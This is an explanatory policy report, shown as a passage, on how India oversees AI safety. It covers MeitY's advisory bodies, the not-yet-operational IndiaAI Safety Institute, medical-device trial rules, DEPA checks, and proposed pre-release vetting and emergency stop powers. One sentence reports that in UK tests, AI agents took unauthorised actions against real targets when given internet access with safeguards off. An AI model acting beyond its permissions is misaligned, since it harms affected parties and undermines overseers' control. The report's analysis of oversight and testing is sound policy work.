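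The officials drafting MeitY's consultation paper seem content with this division of labour. One told the newspaper that sector regulators should go ahead because some industries face much larger risks, whereas "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone". Relying on sector regulators makes sense for risks that depend on how a model is used, such as biased loan decisions, but works less well for capabilities that every user gets, such as help breaking into computers.

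Indian authorities have so far responded to that capability by telling Indian organisations to protect themselves. In April 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency for cybersecurity incidents, published an advisory on defending against frontier AI. In May SEBI told securities firms to strengthen their defences against tools such as Anthropic's Mythos, and set up a task force on AI-related cyber risks. Neither document stops the developer from releasing the model.

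### Medical software and permission to test

In medicine, however, Indian law already requires approval for some tests on people. Since 2020, software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease has counted as a medical device. Under the Medical Devices Rules, 2017, a sponsor needs permission from the Central Licensing Authority before it conducts a clinical investigation of an "investigational" device on human participants. In practice, this is the national drugs regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation. An ethics committee must also approve the study.

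Broadly, a device is investigational if India has not approved a similar one, or if the sponsor wants to test an approved device for a new purpose or after a major change. Requirements are lighter for academic studies if an ethics committee approves them and nobody uses the data to seek a licence. Selling a device requires a manufacturing or import licence, which is separate from permission to investigate it.

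Whether a frontier model falls under these rules depends heavily on the word "intends". A company that markets software for finding tuberculosis in chest X-rays is making a medical device. A company that offers a general assistant, with a notice that it does not give medical advice, will argue that it is not making one, even if thousands of people send the assistant their X-rays. The rules therefore cover a company that designs a product for doctors and runs a proper trial, but may not cover a general chatbot that patients use without supervision.

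The narrow purpose also makes approval practical. An official can ask how often the tuberculosis software misses a case that a radiologist finds, and can refuse permission if the sponsor has no good answer. A general-purpose model has no single error rate that would be enough for an official to decide whether to approve it.

### The DEPA handbook's checks before deployment

A new data-sharing framework would also require checks before deployment. On 30 October 2026 MeitY's secretary, S Krishnan, unveiled a handbook on the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI Training. The framework would let startups, researchers and companies train models on data that hospitals, banks and public agencies do not currently share. The ministry guided the work, and the iSPIRT Foundation, a technology think tank, helped prepare it.

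A hospital removes personal details from a dataset and registers it. A developer then asks to use the data for a stated purpose, and an electronic contract sets the terms. Depending on the version of the process, the developer can download the anonymised data or must train its model in a secure computing environment without access to the raw data. The framework adds statistical noise to the results so that nobody can use them to identify a patient.

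The trained model would then have to pass checks before even a pilot deployment. Lexplosion Solutions' *MeitY Introduces Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture (DEPA) For AI Training* (2026) lists tests for bias and fairness, security and robustness, and whether people can explain the model's decisions, plus large-scale safety testing for high-risk uses. A "competent government authority" would issue guidelines for these checks and could suspend or revoke activities that broke the rules. If India adopted this as written, it would be a strict form of prior approval, since it would apply before the pilot.

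However, it would cover only those who take part. A developer that trains its model on web pages and licensed books, as frontier developers mostly do, would not need the framework's data and would not face its checks. This creates an odd incentive, because a startup that trains a small diagnostic model on carefully protected hospital records would need to pass tests that the maker of a far more capable general model could skip.

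The framework's legal status is also weak. Abrar calls it a draft in *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy*, and the framework's own roadmap starts with pilots in finance and healthcare, though Lexplosion Solutions write as if it were already established. Abrar says the government authority would certify models, while Lexplosion Solutions list certification among the tasks of a body made up of data providers, developers, experts and civil society groups. For now, a hospital or developer would be bound mainly by the contracts it signs when it joins.

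### An example with a developer, a bank and a hospital

Suppose a US company opens a preview of an AI agent to 100,000 people in India in December 2026. The agent answers questions, makes images, and fills in forms and books tickets online for its users. In January, a bank starts using it to handle customer complaints. In February, a hospital starts using it to arrange appointments, and then wants to test whether it can detect early signs of eye disease in retinal photographs.

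The developer can open the preview without filing anything or waiting for a reply. It does not have to register the model or show that it has tested it. In its revised advisory of March 2024, MeitY asks for a warning that the output may be unreliable, and a sensible company would include one. The preview has 100,000 users, far below the threshold for the extra duties placed on large social media platforms.

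The rules on synthetic content apply to the images if the service is an intermediary. It is less clear which rules cover the agent's actions. If the agent books the wrong train or sends a user's tax details to a fraudulent website, the user would probably have to rely on contract or consumer law, because the rules on synthetic content cover only what a tool generates.

The bank does not need the RBI's approval for the agent. But under the RBI's outsourcing directions, a bank remains responsible for the services it buys. It should therefore find out how the developer tested the agent and what happens to customers' data, and reserve the right to audit. If the bank's stockbroking arm also uses the agent, SEBI's regulations make that arm liable for advice it passes on.

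When the hospital uses the agent for appointments, it mainly has to protect patients' records. But if the developer builds a version for detecting eye disease and no similar product has approval in India, the sponsor (the developer or the hospital) needs permission from the drugs regulator and approval from an ethics committee before testing it on patients. It is less clear that these rules apply if a doctor uploads photographs to the general agent, although the risk to the patient could be greater.

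| Who | What they must do | Before whom |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, to open the preview | Nothing | No authority |
| Developer, during the preview | If an intermediary, label realistic images, block unlawful ones and obey removal orders in time | The court or government agency that issues the order |
| Developer, bank or hospital, after a serious cyber incident | Report it within six hours, under directions of 2022 | CERT-In |
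| Bank | Manage the developer as a supplier and remain responsible for the service | The RBI, through its ordinary supervision |
| Stockbroking arm | Answer for outputs it relies on and for clients' data | SEBI |
| Hospital, for appointments | Protect patients' records | No approval; patients can claim compensation for negligence |
| Sponsor of the eye-disease trial | Get permission and ethical approval before it starts | Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation and an ethics committee |
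| All of them, from May 2027 | Comply with the main duties on personal data | Data Protection Board |

None of these authorities examines the underlying model before the 100,000 people start using it. The bank looks at complaints, and the drugs regulator looks at eye disease. If the agent is unusually good at breaking into other organisations' computers, the developer may be the only one that has tested for this, and no Indian rule requires the developer to tell anyone the results.

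The developer keeps changing the agent during the preview, so the bank's contract should give the bank notice of major changes and a chance to repeat its tests. The eye trial needs a fixed version, or at least a plan for changes that the regulator has seen. Otherwise, patients in the final month may be testing a different product from the one in the application.

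## Which bodies oversee AI safety in India, and how are they constituted?

India has an inter-ministerial group that sets AI policy, a committee of experts that advises it, a safety institute that is meant to test models, and regulators for individual industries. MeitY set up the first three. Only the regulators can order companies to do anything, and only within their own industries. The safety institute was still not operating in early December 2026.

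### The design in the 2025 Guidelines

This arrangement comes from the *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025. The committee that wrote them, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wanted existing ministries and regulators to work together rather than under a new AI regulator. It proposed an AI Governance Group to set policy and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) to advise the group. An AI Safety Institute would test systems, do research and draft standards.

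Enforcement would stay with the authorities that already have legal powers, such as the RBI in banking and TRAI in telecoms. The Bureau of Indian Standards and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre would standardise testing and certification procedures.

None of the new bodies was meant to approve models. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* advised regulators against mandatory approvals and licensing conditions "unless deemed necessary", and left each regulator to choose the least burdensome tool that would work in its field. The RBI, for example, could still require banks to get approval for certain uses of AI. This option doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots, because no industry regulator is responsible for them.

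The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents. Companies, regulators and the public would report harms to it, and companies could report their own failures without the threat of penalties. Officials could use it to learn which risks are real in India, but only after harm has happened.

A year later, some regulators had moved faster than others. Mint reports that the insurance regulator set up a group in June 2026 to examine AI governance and how to protect policyholders, and that the health ministry had in February launched a platform for evaluating health AI. It also reports that the measures differ across industries in scope and in whether they can be enforced.

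### The AI Governance and Economic Group

MeitY created the governance group on 13 April 2026 through an office memorandum, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026). The word "Economic" was new to the group's name. According to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body to Steer National Strategy* (2026), the government was also acting on a recommendation in the Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual review of the economy, to create an authority that could align AI use with labour market conditions.

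The AIGEG has ten members. The table compares them with the composition that the Guidelines committee had suggested.

| Seat | Suggested in November 2025 | AIGEG, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | Minister for electronics and IT |
| Vice-chair | None | Minister of state for electronics and IT |
| Principal Scientific Adviser | Chair | Member |
| MeitY | Member | Secretary, who is also the convener |
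| Department of Telecommunications | Member | Secretary |
| Department of Science and Technology | Member | Secretary |
| NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank | Member | Chief executive |
| Department of Economic Affairs | None | Secretary |
| Chief Economic Adviser | None | Member |
| National Security Council Secretariat | None | A representative |
| Ministries of home affairs and external affairs | Members | None |
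| Regulators, including the RBI, SEBI, TRAI and the Data Protection Board | Members | None |

All ten are ministers or government officials. The largest change is that the regulators are no longer included. The AIGEG's job includes coordinating policy across "sectoral regulators", but the RBI and SEBI, which have done the most work on AI, are not members. The group can presumably invite them to meetings, but a guest has less influence over the agenda than a member and less reason to feel bound by the outcome.

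Replacing a scientist with a cabinet minister as chair gives the chair a better chance of settling disputes between ministries, which a scientific adviser can't do. But Ashwini Vaishnaw, who chairs the group as IT minister, also heads the railway ministry and the information and broadcasting ministry, which leaves him less time for AI. Having the same minister head two ministries doesn't guarantee coordination either, since Vaishnaw headed both of the ministries whose talks delayed parts of the IT Rules amendments.

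The memorandum gives the AIGEG nine tasks. Six closely follow the Guidelines committee's proposals:

- coordinate policy across ministries, departments and regulators
- review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines so that companies answer for breaches of local law
- oversee national initiatives on AI governance
- promote responsible innovation and the use of AI in key sectors
- study emerging risks, regulatory gaps and the need to amend laws
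- develop India's position on AI governance

The AIGEG's other three tasks concern the economy. It is to draw up a ten-year roadmap for deploying AI, sort uses of AI by how ready India is for them, and assess AI's effects on jobs in advance, with plans that take account of informal work and regional differences.

Testing models before release isn't on the list, although officials were clearly thinking about dangerous capabilities when they set up the group. One told Business Standard that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model able to break into older software systems, was "just the start", and expected every company in the field to build something similar within two to three years. Officials also described a planned framework that would set boundaries for all companies offering AI tools in India. The group was expected to direct most funding to a few uses that could show measurable results within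 12 to 18 months, probably in health care, agriculture and education.

### Why "deploy, pilot, defer" is not a licence

One of the AIGEG's tasks is to sort AI uses into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". Of its tasks, this sounds the most like prior approval, but the AIGEG has no power to make a company wait, even for a use marked "defer", and the sorting isn't designed to find dangerous models.

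The memorandum bases the categories on four kinds of readiness: data, skills, legal frameworks and the labour market's capacity to adjust. Suppose AI agents that answer calls for insurance companies would put 200,000 call-centre workers out of work, with no retraining available. The AIGEG might choose "defer" even if the technology itself were harmless. It might choose "deploy" for coding assistants, because Indian programmers have the skills and data to use them. If one of those assistants is also very good at hacking into banks, the categories may not reflect that, because they apply to a use of AI and not to a particular model. The legal criterion could cover some safety concerns, such as the lack of a law on who pays when an agent causes harm, but applying it doesn't require testing a model.

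The categories also have no more legal force than the office memorandum, which contains no application procedure or penalty. An insurer that ignored a "defer" label would not break any law.

The label could still have indirect effects. Ministries may decline to fund a deferred use or buy products for it. A regulator could also write the category into its own binding rules. If the insurance regulator did that, insurers would have to comply, but the obligation would come from the regulator's legal powers, not from the AIGEG. The AIGEG's guidelines on companies' compliance with local laws could explain existing duties but not create new ones.

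### The expert committee

MeitY set up the TPEC on the same day through another memorandum, *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026). The ministry's secretary, S Krishnan, chairs it by virtue of his post. Two members are academics: Ravindran, who had led the drafting of the Guidelines, and Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar. The other three represent industry bodies: Nasscom, the main trade association for Indian software and services companies; the Data Security Council of India, which Nasscom set up to work on privacy and cybersecurity; and the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology (MAIT), which represents hardware makers.

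The committee only advises. It briefs the AIGEG on new AI capabilities, possible risks, gaps in regulation, developments abroad and India's diplomacy on AI. MeitY said that the AIGEG sets the direction and the TPEC turns technical and policy questions into advice the group can use, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). Digital India's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* describes it as a "standing" body, so it should keep giving advice rather than dissolve after one report.

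Half of the committee's six seats therefore belong to industry. Including companies makes sense because they often know what the next models can do months before officials find out. But trade associations serve their members, and Nasscom's members include companies that develop and sell AI. If the TPEC advised on whether India needs mandatory testing, three of its members would represent businesses that might have to pay for the tests. The memorandum contains no rule on conflicts of interest.

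The Guidelines committee had asked for a wider mix of expertise, including law, public administration and national security. Krishnan has government experience, but no seat is reserved for a lawyer, a security specialist or a consumer representative. An industry body could send a lawyer, but that lawyer would represent the industry.

Another difficulty is that Krishnan both chairs the committee that gives the advice and convenes the group that receives it. If the two academics concluded that a model MeitY had paid for was unsafe, their warning would reach the AIGEG through Krishnan, the ministry's most senior official. He might pass it on promptly, but the memorandums do not provide for experts to publish their advice or to send it to the group over his objection.

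### What the IndiaAI Safety Institute is meant to do

The IndiaAI Safety Institute was supposed to do the technical work. In October 2024 MeitY consulted companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with several IITs, industry bodies and civil society groups, on how to design it. Officials said that it would not be a regulator and that its frameworks would not be binding, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt mulls setting up Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The participants discussed whether MeitY should house the Institute or at least its secretariat. Some argued that it needed reasonable independence and could be based in academic institutions such as the IITs.

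The ministry chose something in between. In January 2025 it announced an Institute under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for funding AI computing, models, data and training. In its "hub and spokes" design, a central office connected to the ministry works with universities, companies and other partners, which do much of the research.

This design suits some kinds of safety research well. India has many languages, and a university in Chennai is better placed than a new office in Delhi to check a chatbot's Tamil. The design is less suited to testing an unreleased frontier model, because the developer will want strict security and few people with access, and may not trust a dozen partner institutions equally. The central office would probably need its own team and secure computers for that work.

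The Guidelines committee proposed that the Institute test and evaluate AI systems, develop draft standards and accompanying metrics, forecast the effects of AI, train officials, and represent India in the international network of AI safety institutes. The Institute would also give the TPEC and the governance group risk assessments and "updates on industry compliance". The committee did not propose a right to demand a model or a company's test results, so the Institute would depend on what developers agree to share.

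The Institute's work so far consists of research projects. MeitY announced eight when it publicised the Institute in February 2025, according to LatestLY's *IndiaAI Safety Institute Launched by MeitY Under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). By October 2026 there were 13 under the Mission's "Safe and Trusted AI" heading (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*). Lokmat Times gives examples from a government reply: reducing bias, watermarking AI content, and machine unlearning, which means making a model forget particular training data. These projects could produce useful tools, but building them is different from examining a finished model and deciding whether it is dangerous.

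India also has few tests of its own. At the conference Ayush covered, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said the country had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark" (a standard set of tasks for comparing models). Without Indian benchmarks, the Institute would have to rely on tests designed elsewhere, which may miss problems that appear only in Indian languages or settings.

The government does not appear to have published a separate budget for the Institute, but the Mission's budget gives some idea of the scale. It totals 103.72 billion rupees, of which about 45.6 billion is for computing capacity and 19.7 billion for foundation models, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). In the government's original 2024 breakdown, Safe and Trusted AI received about 205 million rupees, or 0.2 per cent of the total.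 That amount can pay for university projects, but probably not for a permanent team that tests frontier models. The United Kingdom's initial investment in its institute was roughly fifty times as much.

### Whether the Institute exists yet

Official documents and news reports conflict on whether India has a safety institute. The Guidelines committee called the institute "recently established" in November 2025. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as "working to build AI safety, security, and trust".

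But in mid-2026 the Mission was still looking for the Institute's first Director. The job advertisement, IndiaAI's *Director* (2026), closed to applicants on 2 June. It offered a contract post in New Delhi, with duties that included finalising the Institute's "scope of work", getting the hub-and-spoke network running and recruiting researchers, engineers and policy specialists. The Director would also oversee the design of model evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. These duties suggest that the Institute did not yet have a settled mandate or a testing team.

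Later statements also suggest that the Institute was still being set up. On 7 October Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer and a joint secretary in MeitY, said the Mission planned more projects after the Institute's "formal constitution", as Ayush reports. Mint wrote on 18 November that work to make the Institute operational was under way. On 3 December, just after its chief global affairs officer met Krishnan in New Delhi, Anthropic said it looked forward to working with the Institute "once it is operational", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to set up applied frontier AI lab in India*.

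NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute* differs from the other sources. In it, unnamed officials said in late November that a safety institute was "being considered". Taken literally, this would mean that the government had not yet decided to have one, nearly two years after announcing it. The officials may have meant a larger role for the Institute under the new law, or a different body. Shrivastava's statement is better evidence because he is named and helps run the programme to which the Institute belongs.

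Most of the conflict disappears if "established" refers to the announcement and the research projects, and "operational" refers to an organisation whose staff can receive and test a model. India had the projects by early 2025 but still had no such organisation by early December 2026.

The second meaning matters more to developers and the public. Rudra Chaudhuri of the Global Innovation Square, writing in Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, points out that no Indian body is dedicated solely to testing the models that companies release to Indian users and offering independent assessments of them. He worries that India will have to accept standards written by others because it can't produce its own evidence. A developer that wants its model tested could approach CERT-In about cybersecurity, as Anthropic has done, but no Indian office has the main job of assessing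 the whole model.

Suppose a bank's security staff discover, a week into a new chatbot's public preview, that it can break into payment systems. The AIGEG could call a meeting and the TPEC could prepare a briefing. CERT-In could warn other banks, and the RBI could tell them to strengthen their defences. The Institute should confirm how serious the problem is, but it has no team to do so. MeitY could ask the company to suspend the preview, or try to block it if the case met one of the grounds in section 69A of the IT Act. It would have to decide based on the bank's evidence and whatever the developer chose to provide.

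### The approval board proposed for government AI

On 6 March 2025 MeitY launched an AI competency framework for public-sector officials. It proposed an AI Governance Board that would review and approve AI projects in government and check that they complied with Indian and international legal requirements.

The board would have had a form of prior approval over the state's own projects only. It could have refused to let a pension office use a chatbot to answer questions about eligibility, but it would have had no authority over a company that offered the same chatbot to the public. This kind of power is also easier to create, because a government doesn't need a new law to decide what its own departments may use.

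No public record shows that the government formed the board. The Guidelines committee left it out of its map of Indian institutions eight months later, and the AIGEG memorandum doesn't mention it. The government seems to have dropped the idea or let the AIGEG take its place. If so, India lost a planned review of whether individual projects were legal, because the AIGEG instead sorts broad uses of AI by readiness.

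### How independent are these bodies?

Independence matters most when a safety finding is inconvenient for the government. In early November 2026, for example, MeitY unveiled EKA-1, a model that Socket AI developed with support from the IndiaAI Mission. If the Institute had been operating and had found a serious flaw in EKA-1 the week before, the Mission would have been in charge of the testers as well as supporting the developer. An official who wanted the launch to go ahead could have asked for more tests or kept the report private.

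The table compares the AIGEG and the Institute with the Data Protection Board and the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB), which regulates nuclear and radiation safety. It describes the AERB as it was in 2012, when the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), the government's auditor, examined its work.

| Test | AIGEG | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Data Protection Board | AERB in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
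| Legal basis | Office memorandum | Part of a government programme; no statute | Act of Parliament | Government order of 1983, using powers in the Atomic Energy Act, 1962 |
| Appointment | Members sit because of their government posts | The Mission hires the Director | Central government, after a selection committee's recommendation | Central government |
| Tenure | As long as they hold those posts | Contract | Two years, renewable | No term guaranteed by the Act |
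| Funding | No budget of its own in the memorandum | IndiaAI Mission | Central government; penalties go to the treasury | Central government's atomic energy budget |
| Power to compel | None over companies | None | Can summon people, demand documents and impose penalties | Could license facilities, but not make rules or set fines |
| Appeal | No binding decisions to appeal against | No binding decisions to appeal against | Appellate tribunal | No independent tribunal |

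The Data Protection Board is the strongest of the four bodies on paper. Parliament created it through the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which describes it as an independent body with some of the powers of a civil court. A company that ignores the Board can face a large penalty, which it can appeal to a tribunal.

Its weakness is that its members have little job security. The central government appoints them for only two years and decides whether to reappoint them, so a member who penalises a government department will need the government's goodwill to stay on. The Act gives members some protection by barring the government from cutting their pay during their term. An AI regulator set up the same way could demand evidence from a developer, but its members might be reluctant to embarrass the ministry.

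India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board shows that a safety body can have substantial duties and still lack independence. It licensed nuclear and radiation facilities for decades, so it did much more than advise. But in 2012 the Comptroller and Auditor General found that the board remained subordinate to the central government and used powers the government had delegated to it. It could not make safety rules and had no say in the size of penalties. It had also never produced the national radiation safety policy that the government had told it to write in 1983.

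The AERB reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman was also the top official of the department that ran India's nuclear programme. MeitY is in a similar position with AI, because the Guidelines committee made it responsible for both adoption and regulation, and it funds Indian models through the Mission. Its minister chairs the AIGEG, and its secretary chairs the TPEC. Chaudhuri argues that the Institute matters as much as the Atomic Energy Commission did when India created it in 1948. The comparison works for scientific ambition and leadership, which is what he has in mind. But the Commission is a much less attractive model for safety oversight, because it promoted nuclear power while the safety regulator reported to it.

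The CAG's other main criticism was that about 91 per cent of India's medical X-ray units were operating without AERB registration. Legal independence alone would not have fixed this, since someone also has to find and inspect the units. An AI regulator would face fewer companies but faster changes, and if it had the power to license models but too few testers, it could leave most new versions of a model unexamined.

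Parliament gave the AERB a statutory basis in a new nuclear law passed in December 2025, thirteen years after the CAG's audit report. That delay is a reason to settle the legal position of an AI safety body early, before ministries get used to controlling it.

MeitY could make some improvements without waiting for Parliament. It could give the Institute's Director a fixed term, let the Institute publish test results without the ministry's clearance, and add members to the TPEC who have no commercial interest in AI. A later minister could reverse these changes with another memorandum. A power to demand a model from an unwilling developer, or to stop a public test, would need a statute.

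It is still undecided whether any body will get such a power. Officials expect the government's consultation paper to include the question of who should regulate AI, according to Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*.

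## What is the Indian government planning to require before release?

The government says it will introduce a law on AI, but nobody has said on the record that companies will need permission to release a model. Reports of checks before release come from officials who spoke anonymously. MeitY's consultation paper should show which of their ideas the ministry supports, but by early December 2026 there was no sign that MeitY had published it.

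The on-record statements of the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, and the ministry's secretary, S Krishnan, are good evidence that the government wants a law, but so far neither has said much publicly about what it would require. The unnamed officials gave more detail, but they were mostly describing options, which the ministry can easily drop because nobody has put their name to them.

### The view in 2025 that India did not need an AI law

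In November 2025 the official position was that existing laws were enough. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* took this view "given the current assessment of risks" and listed new laws among the long-term steps, after voluntary commitments and amendments to existing laws. Krishnan said at the launch that the focus was on "using existing legislation wherever possible", according to the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025).

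On 19 December the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, repeated this position in a reply to the Rajya Sabha. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025) records him saying that the Guidelines introduced no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies. With no body to approve models, the government was far from proposing prior approval.

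Krishnan also said that month that the government would not introduce new regulations unless they were unavoidable. In Storyboard18's *India unlikely to rush new AI regulations*, he argues that intellectual property law and the new data protection law already address many of the issues AI raises. Neither law addresses a model's ability to break into other people's computers, which worried officials a few months later.

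### The June plan for a sandbox and an emergency stop

After MeitY set up the AIGEG in April 2026, the group began work on a risk framework and a proposed law. Unnamed officials told Business Standard in June that the framework would contain dos and don'ts for AI tools and services, and rules for frontier developers dealing with Indian users. One official said that people in India often use AI very differently from people elsewhere. That is a good reason to test models in Indian conditions, because a developer that has tested its safeguards only in English does not know how well they work in Marathi.

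The framework would also establish a regulatory sandbox in which companies should develop and operate their products. Taken literally, this would keep every AI product in the sandbox for as long as it was in use, which is hard to believe. The Guidelines committee had proposed a narrower sandbox, in which a company would get some legal immunity while it tried out a new technology under constraints. In return, the company would publish what it had tested, which guardrails it had applied and what risks it had seen. The June account does not mention immunity, so it is unclear whether the sandbox would be a benefit companies apply for or a stage they must go through.

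The officials' plan also included emergency powers to order a company to stop a particular AI tool or service. These powers could apply after release, and would let the government stop harmful tools that it may not be able to block under section 69A of the IT Act. For example, an agent that empties its users' bank accounts may not meet any of that section's grounds for blocking.

The June account leaves out what would count as an emergency, who could give the order, how long it could last and whether the company could appeal. These details also matter to the company's customers. A bank that relied on the agent to answer its phones could suddenly lose its customer service.

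The government also wanted AI to spread quickly. On 17 June the prime minister issued a statement on ensuring its safe, rapid and efficient rollout, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology policies.

### The July debate on developers' liability

In July officials discussed who should be liable when a model causes harm. Unnamed sources told Business Standard that a major question was whether frontier developers should have safe harbour. The proposed law might also cover synthetic media, consent for the use of data, and ownership of the data that models process.

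The July officials and the Guidelines committee read the present law differently. The officials regarded developers as intermediaries. If they are, the new law would have to take away their safe harbour. The committee thought section 79's immunity did not seem to cover many systems that generate or modify content. If the committee is right, developers of those systems are already exposed to lawsuits, and they are the ones who would want the new law to change that.

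Liability affects testing even if nobody needs permission to release a model. The committee favoured graded liability, which would depend on a company's role, the level of risk and how much care the company took. A developer that had tested its model thoroughly could then use the results in its defence. Parliament could also give safe harbour only to developers that met a testing standard, although the reported accounts don't mention this idea. The weakness of relying on liability is that a small developer could go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims of a large cyberattack.

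The law would also have to divide responsibility between developers and their customers. Sagar Vishnoi, co-founder of Future Shift Labs, said in NDTV's *AI Consultation Paper* (2026) that many Indian firms using AI agents have only four or five staff. He argued that a small business should not bear all the risk when the developer controls the system. A five-person travel agency cannot test a frontier model, so making the agency solely liable would do little to make the model safer.

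The AIGEG and its expert committee wanted the rules to focus first on high-impact sectors such as finance and public services, according to one official. They also wanted the government to set up the IndiaAI Safety Institute faster, to speed up India's access to models such as Anthropic's Mythos. That goal is hard to combine with vetting models, because the Institute may be reluctant to fail a model if it has to persuade foreign developers to share their best ones with India.

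### The minister's announcement in October

Vaishnaw announced the change of policy on 8 October, at the launch of a World Bank report. He promised a consultation paper within 30 days and said it would form the basis for regulating AI. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, lists the themes as safety and security, a human-first approach, skills, inclusion and restricting harm. "Safety and security" could include testing before release, but Vaishnaw did not promise such testing.

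He also said that a law alone could not regulate AI and that India needed a "techno-legal approach", which means building legal requirements into the design of the technology. For example, a chatbot could automatically label every image it generates. Hindustan Times reported in early November that MeitY expects industry to do much of the implementation and to take primary responsibility for problems such as cybersecurity risks and deepfakes. That sounds closer to self-regulation than to a government office that inspects models.

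On 23 October Vaishnaw said that the risks of AI had "crossed a threshold" and that the time had come for a law. He did not say which risks he meant. The officials who spoke in June and July had mentioned Mythos's ability to penetrate older software, so cybersecurity was probably an important reason. The Guidelines committee had rejected a separate law only on the basis of the risks it saw at the time, so the change is a smaller reversal than it sounds.

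In the same speech, Vaishnaw criticised what he called the European approach of trying to "swat" every innovation early, and said India had always favoured innovation. Hindustan Times took this as a sign that the law would regulate harms rather than create a licensing regime. That reading is reasonable, but a law mostly about harms could still require approval for the few most capable models released each year.

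Vaishnaw also wanted India's rules to be "globally aligned". According to NDTV's *AI Law In India Soon* (2026), he expected countries with the largest AI industries to agree on "fundamental principles by which AI has to be judged" and named nuclear energy as the model. Common tests would save developers from repeating the same work in every country, but India could wait a long time for other governments to agree on them.

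One of his plans would involve checks before use. Aryan reports that the government will draw up a list of startups and companies allowed to bid for AI projects in central and state departments. A company not on the list could still sell to the public, so being listed is a condition for government contracts and not for release.

### What unnamed officials suggested in late October

The unnamed officials who spoke to NDTV in late October gave the most detailed account of possible requirements before release. The table lists the options they described, with examples of what each could mean in practice.

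| Option | What it could mean for a developer | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting before rollout | Show that the model has adequate safeguards | Who would review the evidence, and whether they could refuse |
| Sandbox testing | Let researchers study the model in a controlled environment | Who would run the tests, and for how long |
| Limits on functions | Release the model without its ability to attack software | Who would decide which functions are too dangerous |
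| Limits on users | Let banks' security teams use functions that the public cannot | How the developer would check who its users are |
| Controls on agents | Require a person to approve sensitive actions, and provide a way to stop the agent | Which actions count as sensitive |

The limits on functions and users could make vetting more practical, because a reviewer wouldn't have to choose between blocking a useful model and releasing its most dangerous abilities to everyone. For example, the reviewer could let banks use a model to find holes in their own software while the public gets a version that refuses such requests. The developer would then have to show that people can't easily get round the refusals.

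Sandbox tests also carry risks. NDTV notes that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions against real targets when they had internet access and some safeguards were off. An Indian rule requiring sandbox testing would therefore need to specify how isolated the sandbox must be.

The controls on agents are the easiest to test. Vaishnaw's call for a way to stop AI that goes out of control could mean a legal power, an off switch built by the developer, or both. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told NDTV that a working switch has to block the agent's new requests to use other software, revoke its access, cancel its pending jobs and show the status of each action. He added that stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. If an owner stops an agent after it has paid seven of twenty suppliers,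 the other thirteen payments should not go out, and the owner needs a record of the first seven to correct any mistakes. A tester can check both before release and get a clear answer, which is much harder for a question such as whether a chatbot is safe.

Officials were still considering whether to define frontier models by computing power, capability, or some combination. A combined approach could select models by computing power and test only those for dangerous abilities. This would take less work than testing every model, but it would miss a small model with one very dangerous skill. Padmanabhuni proposes basing requirements on what a system is allowed to do, such as the tools it can use and the decisions it can carry out. A model that only answers questions would then be treated differently from the same model with access to a company's bank account. This approach suits agents better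 than frontier models in general, because one model can power thousands of products with different permissions.

None of these accounts makes clear whether the requirements would apply to public testing. The officials talked about checks before a model "rolls out" and before "wider deployment". A preview for 50,000 people could count as a rollout or as testing that comes before wider deployment. If the law treats it as testing, the public could be using a model before anyone had vetted it.

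### Why the officials want an Act of Parliament

The officials told NDTV that India needs a statute to impose such requirements because, unlike the United States, it cannot rely on executive powers. The officials were anonymous, but their account of the law is consistent with MeitY's failed attempt to require permission in March 2024. Article 19 of the Constitution protects citizens' right to carry on a business, and the state needs a law to restrict that right. Foreign developers can't invoke Article 19, but MeitY would still need a legal power to give them orders.

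Acts give the government some executive powers, such as blocking information under section 69A, but no existing Act clearly allows a ministry to keep a general-purpose model off the market until the developer has tested it. The June plan for emergency stop orders also lacks a clear basis in an existing Act. One official said in June that the risk framework was needed to give the government legal authority to hold companies accountable, but a framework cannot provide that authority unless an Act or valid rules support it.

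The officials want the law to contain "suitable enabling provisions". This usually means that Parliament grants a general power and the government sets the details through rules. This approach would work well for a computing-power threshold, which could be out of date in a year, because a ministry can change it much faster than Parliament can. It is riskier for the power to refuse a release. If an Act let the government require "appropriate assessments" of frontier models without further detail, MeitY could later try to turn the assessments into a licence without another vote. To prevent this, Parliament would have to state in the Act whether anyone can block a release, on what grounds and with what right of appeal.

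The officials also said a company operating in India will have to follow Indian law. This is easiest to enforce against a developer with an office, staff or paying customers in the country. A developer with none of these could ignore a testing rule, and the government's main response would be to block its website.

### How the November reports differ

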